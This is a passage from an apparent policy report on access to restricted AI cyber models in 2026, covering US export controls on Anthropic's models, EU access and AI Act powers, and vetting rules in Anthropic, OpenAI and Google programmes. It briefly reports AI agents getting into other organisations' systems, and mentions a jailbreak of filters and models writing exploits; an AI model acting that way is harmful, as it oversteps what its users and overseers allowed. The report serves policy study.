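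Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If a Chinese model can do this, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese users does not deny them that ability.

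The published evidence favors Anthropic's side of the technical argument. But Anthropic tested only what was in Amazon's report, and officials may have feared that a more determined person could get further with the same method. The government has not published its own assessment. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and when members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he named CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but Anthropic's account makes it harder to tell what CAISI found that warranted a worldwide ban.

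The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's vetted users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable's filters gave them nothing new. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) gives another reason for the controls, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. That reason would fit the military-intelligence authority much better, but neither Anthropic nor Sacks mentions it when explaining the order, and it shouldn't carry much weight without support.

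On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them against the same standard, whether it had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume.

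### Who kept access and who got it back

The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but not the older Mythos Preview. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, citing Bloomberg, reports that several companies in Project Glasswing still had access to the preview. The only companies named as confirming this were the network company Cisco and the security firm Dragos, both American.

The same article lists ENISA among the participants that lost access, which is evidence that it had a working model in June and not only an agreement. But ENISA may have lost its place in the programme before its staff started using a model, since according to every later account, its testing began in September. If it was using a model by 12 June, it had access for less than two weeks before an American order ended it.

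The clearest case so far of officials deciding who gets a restricted model came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote again to allow "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. An annex to his letter listed more than 100 partners, all in the United States, including companies and government agencies. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Access now depended on whether a person's employer was on the government-approved list, rather than on the person's nationality. A French analyst could use the model at an approved American bank, for example, but not at a bank in Paris.

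Fable 5 stayed off for four more days. Then, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In a letter seen by Reuters, which Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes, Lutnick based the decision on three promises from Anthropic:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before others raise them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
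- to report malicious activity to the government

The department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these promises or if "circumstances change". According to Cyber Security News (2026), BIS had also re-evaluated the risk that the models would reach forbidden users. Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

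Anthropic's one visible technical change was a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. Its other commitments will probably matter more. It promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. By the end of June it had also promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, after officials worried in April about their share of Anthropic's computing power.

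### The case for controlling the technology

States have long restricted dual-use technology, and few people in this dispute deny their right to do so. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected that the June order did not come from a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

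The best argument for acting as fast as Commerce did is that wrongly suspending a model only deprives customers of it for some weeks, while wrongly leaving it running may let a hostile intelligence service learn of flaws in American power grids, and that knowledge can't be taken back. An export attorney makes this argument in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calling the government's case persuasive and concluding that it should stop the export first and settle the technical merits afterwards.

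This argument works only if the suspension actually keeps a capability from the hostile service. A Chinese model could reproduce the demonstration, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking skills. The suspension also harmed security. Broadband Breakfast's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration within days to lift the order, because they thought it could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, made a similar point in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences, and the suspension stopped that work.

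Nationality is also a crude measure of risk. The order would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while denying it to the foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair its safeguards.

Some critics think the target was Anthropic. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the order as export control applied selectively to "a disfavored firm", with no published criteria, three months into the company's legal fight with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged this reading when he celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic. But the administration was evidently worried about OpenAI's models too, although only Anthropic received an order. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman,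 wrote that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

### What allies learned

The day after the shutdown, Euronews summed up the European reaction in the headline *'Wake-up call'* (2026). Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and said the EU had to secure its own "AI sovereignty", meaning that Europe should not depend on systems another government can turn off. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, also cited the episode before the G7 summit to warn against relying too heavily on American technology, according to *US Clears Anthropic to Bring Back Mythos 5* from The State of AI, a newsletter-style site and a weaker source than the others.

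The shutdown did limited damage, which can make these reactions look excessive. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and was gone for less than three weeks, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. Americans lost both models at the same hour as everyone else. But a European organisation deciding whether to build its security work around Mythos has to plan for a far worse case, in which a model is shut down after hospitals and utilities have relied on it for a year.

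Foreign security partners were worse off than the public. American infrastructure operators had Mythos 5 back after two weeks, but foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting on 30 June, when they no longer needed a licence. Anthropic said that day that it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" to extend access to its other partners, American and international. The Commission confirmed ENISA's access only in September. So for at least part of that summer, the government could influence which foreign defenders had the model even though no order was in force.

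In June, Lutnick's letter put allies such as Germany and Britain in the same position as Russia. Even an order limited to hostile countries might have shut Fable 5 down everywhere, because Anthropic couldn't tell a Russian user from a British one. Developers can now make this distinction much better for restricted models, because people who apply for access have to prove who they are. The government could therefore aim a future order more narrowly and spare its allies. But a developer could also cut off foreign users without interrupting service for Americans, and Washington would then face much less pressure to end the outage.

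Some companies have already restricted access by location themselves. According to heise online, JPMorgan Chase, one of the original Glasswing partners, cut off access for its staff in Hong Kong. Foreign customers can keep a second model ready, as Greenberg Traurig advised, but if that model is also American, the same kind of order could restrict it too.

### The government's role since June

The executive order of 2 June still describes early government review as voluntary. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now understand his bureau can restrict how widely a model spreads if they decline. HSF Kramer asks how voluntary the review can be after what happened to Anthropic, and Kessler's testimony largely answers that question. A company may decline review, but it then risks a letter that can take its newest product off the market.

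The US government's most settled role is in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has let security teams apply for Mythos models since October. As far as Anthropic's published rules show, most applicants deal only with the company. But Anthropic reviews every application for the highest tier, Specialized Access, "in depth in collaboration with the US government" (*Cyber Verification Program*). This tier is for teams that carry out authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, aircraft software and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic aims to answer applications for the lowest tier in two days and the middle tier in two weeks, but sets no target for Specialized Access because the joint review takes longer.

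Anthropic does not say which agency takes part, or whether it can veto an applicant or treats foreign applicants differently. There are good reasons to involve a government. Intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for someone else, which a company checking business registrations could easily miss. And most organisations that run critical infrastructure don't need this tier, since Anthropic says the lowest one suits their defensive work. An applicant that is waiting for a decision, or never gets one, can still use a lower tier that it qualifies for.

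A European grid operator that needs Specialized Access must show that it is authorized to test the grid and describe the attacks it wants to try that the middle tier does not allow. If Anthropic passes these details to the US government, the operator will have revealed to a foreign government where it thinks its network might be weak, and that government will then have a say in whether the operator gets the best tool for checking for those weaknesses.

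## Why did the EU wait longer than Britain, and what can it require?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Britain already had a government institute that tested unreleased models with their developers' consent. The EU had a regulator with hiring problems and a cybersecurity agency that had no arrangement for using such a model. This difference explains most of the EU's longer wait in April and May 2026. From June, American policy and slow talks over terms mattered more, and EU regulation probably played a small part throughout. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand access to frontier models to evaluate them, but the AI Act does not give hospitals, banks or security agencies a right to use them for their own defence.

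### How Britain's institute got in first

No British law obliged Anthropic to let UK AISI test the model. According to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, Britain has no regulation comparable to the EU AI Act, so the institute depends on developers agreeing to work with it. At the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several developers, including Anthropic, had accepted the principle of government testing before release.

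The institute then became a useful partner for AI companies. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the institute has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff. It can pay above standard rates, and it has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By April it had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch.

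Anthropic stood to gain from the arrangement because a government institute's results were more convincing than its own. A developer that shares an unreleased model also has to trust the recipient to keep the model and any flaws it finds secure. UK AISI had a record of doing this, while the EU bodies still had to work out how to.

The AI Office has more than 125 staff, including a safety unit, according to The Decoder, but it exists to enforce a law and only some of its staff test models. In autumn 2025, key leadership posts were vacant. Its rigid pay scales put off people from private companies, and hiring took so many months that candidates accepted other jobs.

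But technical skill alone was not enough to get access. In April, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos Preview, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI, an established technical agency, learned something from those talks about how the model worked, but could not test it. France and Spain also have new AI bodies, INESIA and AESIA, and neither is known to have had early access. Britain's advantage probably came as much from its working relationship with the developers as from its expertise.

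The EU's closest counterpart to UK AISI is the AI Office, not ENISA, whose job is network defence. No public report appears to show the AI Office testing any Mythos model, so on that comparison the EU's wait is longer than five months.

### What held up the talks with ENISA

By 17 April the Commission was already discussing the cyber models with Anthropic, according to *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026). In May its spokesman Regnier told journalists that there had been "four or five meetings". The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that these had not led to access. Around the same time, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation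 came at short notice.

Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials then arranged to visit Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May. Within days, Anthropic had offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing. At least three issues remained unsettled.

The first was security on the European side. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quotes a source who said the two sides still needed "an appropriate framework guaranteeing secure access to the model". Anyone who stole an ENISA login could use a restricted model with some of its filters off, and ENISA's results would amount to a list of unrepaired flaws in European systems.

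The EU also wanted to settle how much access Anthropic would have to its systems when European bodies used Mythos. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the talks covered this question. Because Mythos runs on remote servers, customers have to send it the code they want it to examine, and an AI agent testing a live network needs permission to act inside it. If ENISA used the model on a border-control database, for example, an American company's servers could end up holding details of that database's weaknesses. The EU therefore had a good security reason to limit Anthropic's access, but Anthropic also had one to want access, since it needs to see enough of what users do to notice misuse.

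The third matter was how far ENISA could use the model. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), drawing on news agencies, describes months of intense negotiation over this. The outcome was that ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes.

UK AISI's main published test ran on a simulated company network, so Anthropic did not need access to a real British government system. Part of the EU's delay therefore came from making a harder request, that a public body use the model for security work as well as evaluate it.

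### When does the AI Act apply to a restricted model?

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) belongs in this category. The Commission can also designate a model below that line. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS sees little doubt that Mythos Preview would qualify, partly because the Act's introductory text lists offensive cyber capabilities as a systemic risk.

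A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. It must then:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- report serious incidents to the AI Office
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and misuse

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a detailed but voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. CMS explains that signatories must finish a full assessment two weeks before they put a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Code also calls for qualified outside evaluators, whose reports go to the AI Office.

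The EU's Code gives "staging the access to the model" as an example of a safety measure, and Anthropic did this when it gave Mythos Preview to a few users first. The Commission could therefore hardly object to Anthropic limiting early access, though it could object to how Anthropic chose the users.

Most of these duties depend on the developer "placing" the model on the EU market. Freshfields explains that, under the Act, this happens when the developer first makes the model available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Remote access through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model, is enough. The Commission also counts purely internal use if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act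 means.

The Act also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Its coverage of a restricted preview therefore depends on who has the model and what they are doing with it. Mythos's status under the Act changed over the year.

In April, all of Anthropic's named partners were American. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU had been sidelined because Anthropic hadn't released the model on the market. Regnier agreed that the cyber models were not yet available in the EU, but argued that the Code still obliged Anthropic to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the research exception. That exception doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS doubted that Project Glasswing counted as such testing. That reading seems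 generous, since Anthropic's partners were using the model to repair software in use around the world. Still, the model had no known users in the EU, so Anthropic had a good argument that most of its duties had not begun.

That argument became much weaker in June, when Anthropic admitted organisations from seven EU countries. The Commission's account of "placing on the market" does not require a public launch, a price or a minimum number of customers, so one Dutch water company with a commercial login would apparently be enough. No court has ruled on this, and a company might argue that a security partnership is a form of testing.

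The case for applying the Act is stronger still for Mythos 5 and later versions, because Anthropic sells the same underlying model to Europeans under the name Fable 5. The Act's duties attach to the model, so it would be odd if removing some filters took the more dangerous version outside the law. When an outside company modifies someone else's model, the Commission usually treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the change used more than a third of the original training compute. Switching off a filter uses almost none, which weakens any argument by Anthropic that the unfiltered version is a different model.

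The doubtful case is a powerful model that a developer gives only to partners outside the EU, as Anthropic did in April. Anthropic's November pause on releasing new frontier models to the public makes that case more likely to recur. The Commission has not clarified the matter. In September it declined to tell journalists which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

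### Did EU regulation cause the delay?

There is a reasonable case that EU law contributed to the delay. A developer that keeps a model out of the EU avoids the notification, the risk assessment and, since August, possible fines. Britain has no such law, and its institute had Mythos in April. The Commission may also have made Anthropic warier in May, when Regnier said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers it would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to the model.

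The timing of other countries' access is evidence against this. Companies from Australia, Canada, India and New Zealand, none of which has a law like the AI Act, joined Project Glasswing on the same day in June as companies from the seven EU members. If regulation had delayed Europe's access, companies from those four countries should have joined earlier. Most of the world waited along with the EU, so the question is why Britain's institute did not.

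OpenAI's behaviour supports the same conclusion. It faced the same law and offered its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to EU bodies in May. OpenAI was risking less with that model, which weakens the evidence, but the offer does show that a large American developer could operate under the AI Act and still offer access. Anthropic had also signed the Code, and it cited misuse when explaining the limits on access, as heise online reports.

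The timing also doesn't fit the regulatory explanation. ENISA was confirmed as a user on 10 September, 39 days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers. A company avoiding the EU for fear of the AI Office would have had more reason to do so in September than in May.

Washington's June export-control directive was in force for 18 of the 156 days between the April announcement and the September confirmation, and it can't account for the first two months. The White House's objection in late April may have slowed Anthropic down, but nobody has shown that EU bodies were on the list at issue. Another 72 days passed after the directive ended on 30 June. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over foreign partners and arguing with ENISA over terms, and the public record doesn't show how much of the wait was due to each.

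A lack of institutions best explains why the EU waited 55 days for the June offer. Daniel Privitera, who founded the Berlin AI nonprofit KIRA, told Politico in April that Europe had no plan for securing access to frontier models. The Commission had to improvise one through meetings and a trip to California, while UK AISI was already publishing results. But better institutions would not have protected the EU from American policy. By September UK AISI, like ENISA, reportedly lacked access to the newest model, Mythos 5.1.

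### What can the AI Office demand since August?

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office had to rely mostly on cooperation. It can now require information from a developer, require access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). As a last resort, the Commission can make a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

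Under Article 92 of the Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the documents the Office has received aren't sufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

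A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, sets the procedure. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what it covers, including the technical means of access, the choice of experts and the protection of confidential information. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that, under the draft, the Commission could have asked for a model's weights and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. That access could let an evaluator study a restricted model without the filters applied to ordinary customers.

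The AI Office has started by sending developers formal requests for information. The first went out on 24 August, and developers of models with systemic risk got extra ones, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Monitoring is directly relevant to trusted-access programmes because it is a large part of what is supposed to make them safe.

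*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after two incidents during the summer in which their AI agents got into other organisations' systems. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers said the Act's research exception may exclude the incidents if the agents were being tested before release. The outcome will also matter for restricted models, because a wider exception would let a developer run a model among chosen partners for longer before the AI Office has any say.

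Regnier reminded developers on 11 September that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". This threat is a strange way to get a restricted model into Europe, because a recall would leave European defenders with less than they had before. The power gives the EU leverage only because Anthropic and OpenAI also want to sell their ordinary models to a market of about 450 million people, and the Commission would have to be willing to put those sales at risk.

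### A power to evaluate and a right to use

The AI Office's power to evaluate a model does not let anyone in Europe use the model for defence. Suppose its experts find that Mythos 5.2 can break into a kind of server that many hospitals run. The AI Office can make Anthropic deal with that risk and can pass on a warning. But Article 92 does not empower it to make Anthropic give the hospitals access to the model. The AI Office may request access for itself for only two purposes, and searching the hospitals' software for flaws is not one of them.

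No other part of the AI Act gives defenders a right to use restricted models, and the Commission did not identify such a right elsewhere in EU law in its July plan for getting them access. Existing law mostly puts duties on defenders. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main law on the security of essential services, requires operators in 18 sectors to manage their cybersecurity risks. An electricity company, for example, must protect its grid against attackers who may have very capable models, but it has no right to use the model that would help it most.

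ENISA also got Mythos 5 by agreement, after what Regnier, quoted by AFP, called "constructive engagement". There is no sign that the Commission used its new powers to get the model. Those powers would not have suited ENISA's purpose, which was to work with the model, not to investigate Anthropic.

### The Action Plan of July 2026

The European Commission set out its position on 7 July, a week after Washington lifted the export controls, in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission accepts that developers may have good safety reasons to restrict a model, but objects that access depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions" and that developers often don't reveal their criteria.

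The main remedy is a European Blueprint for structured access, which the Commission and ENISA are to write by the end of 2026. The Commission wants it to contain:

- criteria for access, set separately for EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers
- security conditions that these users would have to meet
- a mechanism to speed up access for those who qualify, and to get developers to tell the EU early about planned programmes
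- measures to take if a developer or a foreign government cuts off a model

The last item is plainly a response to the events of June, but the Commission doesn't yet say what those measures would be. Separately, it says it will explore buying access jointly with member states, which might get smaller countries better terms but would not help if the seller were ordered not to sell.

The Blueprint will be guidance and, according to the plan, "will not introduce new obligations for providers". Virkkunen told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, and The Record concludes that the plan has no legal force. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes it as mostly recommendations from a Commission that has to negotiate for access to American models.

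By early December the Commission did not appear to have published the Blueprint. Its page *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, last updated on 24 November, still says the Commission will develop the Blueprint with ENISA. The criteria are therefore unknown, and so is whether Anthropic or OpenAI would follow them.

Guidance could still be useful. In the spring, Anthropic had no obvious way to tell which of thousands of European organisations needed the model most, and a list from ENISA would have given it a starting point. Guidance would also make refusals easier to question, because a company that turned down an applicant who met every published criterion would be expected to explain why. The risk is that Europe adds a second approval process. Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) warns that developers could face inconsistent European and American procedures. A Polish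 grid operator might satisfy the Blueprint and still have to pass Anthropic's own review, plus the US government's if it wanted the highest tier. The G7 countries discussed a shared framework for "trusted partners" at their June summit, but had announced no concrete progress by July.

The plan's evaluation capacity is the part that most resembles UK AISI. The Commission will invite bids to set it up and expects it to be running in 2027 (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It would test models for dangerous capabilities, including in cybersecurity, and check whether developers' safeguards work. It will not certify models or enforce the Act. Developers could use it as the outside evaluator that the Code calls for, and the AI Office would get its reports.

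This addresses the right weakness, since the Commission says that most of the leading external evaluators are based outside the EU. It would also give developers a reason to share models early, which is how UK AISI got started. But a new body will need the staff and the record of discretion that UK AISI took years to acquire, and if it hires on the AI Office's terms, it may have the same trouble recruiting as the AI Office.

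A third measure is a secure platform where infrastructure operators and public authorities can try AI on realistic copies of their systems. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, are to build it by the end of 2026. A railway could then find out whether a model can safely test its signalling software before using it on live systems. Participants have to bring their own access keys and pay their own costs. The platform will help organisations that already have a restricted model to use it well, but an organisation that Anthropic has turned down will be able to test only the models it can get elsewhere.

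### Could European models end the dependence?

The Commission's longer-term answer is to build frontier models in Europe. It has awarded supercomputer time to a consortium called EUROPA for an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, and it is working with France and Germany on a European Frontier AI Initiative.

The Commission says its aim will take "hundreds of billions of euro", mostly from private investors, but The Record cites only €200 million for research on AI and cybersecurity and €100 million of investment in strategic defence companies. It also notes that Meta alone expects capital spending of around $125 billion this year. No frontier laboratory has its headquarters in the EU. A European model two years behind the American ones might be good for many things, but it would not find the flaws that attackers could find with newer models.

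The Commission also leaves a conflict in its plan unresolved. It favours open-source models because nobody can switch them off from abroad, but the Blueprint assumes that a developer keeps control of its model, which is no longer true once people can download it. If EUROPA or a successor produced a model as good at hacking as Mythos, the EU would have to choose between publishing it and restricting it. Publishing it would make it available at once to Europe's hospitals and to the gangs that attack them. If the EU restricted it, European officials would face the questions about fairness that they now put to Anthropic, though Europeans would at least have courts and elected bodies to complain to.

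A European model would protect against another order like the one in June if it ran on computers in Europe. But Europe would probably still depend on American designs for the advanced chips needed to train the model.

In the meantime, the Commission advises organisations to start with the models they can already get, including open ones, and to patch faster. This is sound advice for the many known flaws that nobody has fixed yet. It helps less with flaws that only the newest models can find, because European companies still need an American developer's permission to use those models. Some companies aren't waiting for Mythos, including the French bank BNP Paribas, which heise online reports has expanded its partnership with the Paris company Mistral AI to prepare for more powerful cyber models.

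## How do the programmes vet users and limit what they can do?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each run a trusted-access programme for security work. All three check who applicants are, require them to protect their accounts, and limit what they may do with the model. The companies can check identity fairly well, but have much more difficulty telling whether a user has permission to attack a particular system. For that, they mostly rely on the user's word and on monitoring.

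### Anthropic's three tiers

Every tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers the same models, including Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The tiers differ in how much security work a user can do before a filter blocks it. In early December Anthropic offered these three:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
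| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Account needed | Any paid plan | Enterprise plan or API | Enterprise plan or API |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A red team simulates attacks to test an organisation's defences. Red Team reviews currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand.

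At every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bans any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so an approved red team gets no extra help with biology.

Applicants prove their identity through Persona, an outside verification company. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a person must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Scans, student cards and digital IDs don't count. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

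Anthropic also requires account security measures, because a thief could use a stolen login. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password). It must also replace its API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will need a phishing-resistant login (one that a fake login page can't capture), and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys.

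Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant logins, accounts on the organisation's own domain, devices it controls, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. Specialized Access adds malware protection and single sign-on, which lets staff reach all their systems through one central login.

Defense applicants only have to describe their security work, but Red Team applicants have to document it. What Anthropic asks for depends on the kind of team:

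- An in-house red team names its lead and rough size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It shows that its organisation has a serious security programme, for example with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international security standard) or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. It also needs one proof of skill, such as certified testers or published research.
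- A testing firm needs one credential in its own name. This can be an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident-response teams), the right to assign CVE numbers (the catalogue numbers of publicly known flaws), or recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw.
- A smaller firm with none of these must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services and have at least two certified testers. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months.
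- A government red team follows the in-house rules but doesn't have to document a wider security programme.

Testing firms can meet the credential rule fairly easily, since credit for finding one recent flaw is enough. That credit shows the firm can find bugs, but a criminal group could do that too. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so it can still turn down a firm it distrusts. It reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government.

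After approval, an administrator at the organisation usually has to switch on the access for particular staff. On Claude Console, the site where customers manage API use, every administrator counts towards the limit of 75 or 25. If the organisation goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back under.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's scheme has changed more often than Anthropic's. The May version is the easiest to understand because OpenAI published responses to the same requests at different access levels. One request was for a working demonstration of CVE-2025-55182, a known flaw in React, a popular website-building toolkit. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool for spotting affected versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access built a vulnerable test server and an exploit that worked on it.

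The next request was to run the exploit against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and suggested ways for users to check their own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to try the attack and record the response.

In August OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work. A security request to an OpenAI model can go unanswered because a separate filter blocks it or because the model declines it as a result of how OpenAI trained it. Blue removed the filter from the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Red gave access to a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to decline less often.

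OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured the difference on advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the filter on and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. OpenAI ran the test itself, and it measured willingness rather than skill. Blue gave almost no extra help to defenders who need to write exploits, though it may help a good deal with routine work, which the test left out.

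In one published example, the request was for a Mac program that gets around the system's password prompts and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Of the four versions shown, only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. A penetration tester might need that program to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use the same program without changing it.

By the end of November, OpenAI had newer models and had divided them up like this (the table leaves out some older ones):

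| | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6-Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access | No access |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | No access | No access |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Separate approval needed |

Blue therefore makes no difference on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest general model. In August, OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals as well as organisations, but it now accepts only organisations, with a few exceptions.

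OpenAI has stricter account rules for individuals than Anthropic does. An individual needs a paid plan, the Advanced Account Security setting turned on, and a physical security key that plugs into or taps against a device. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. When the user registers the key, OpenAI checks signed information from it to confirm the key's model. Biometric Update reports that the identity check also covers a government ID and "trust signals" such as the condition of the person's device.

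Persona runs a business check on each organisation, and OpenAI then decides internally whether the organisation is suitable. For Red, organisations must enforce single sign-on, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. For GPT-6 Cyber, they must normally also list the internet addresses their API requests will come from. In June, OpenAI told customers in *Trusted Access for Cyber* to keep a separate organisation or workspace for internal security work. They can now usually set aside a project within an existing organisation instead, which is easier for a company that also sells products built on OpenAI's models.

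### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 partners worldwide. They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model they can run inside CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing flaws. Google is starting with governments, operators of critical infrastructure (including healthcare) and companies whose software many others depend on.

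Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on applicants' security history and "record of ethical operations". Partners may give access only to their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams. They must use phishing-resistant logins and track which employees use the model, and they may not share or resell it. Permitted work includes analysing malware and simulating attacks with authorisation.

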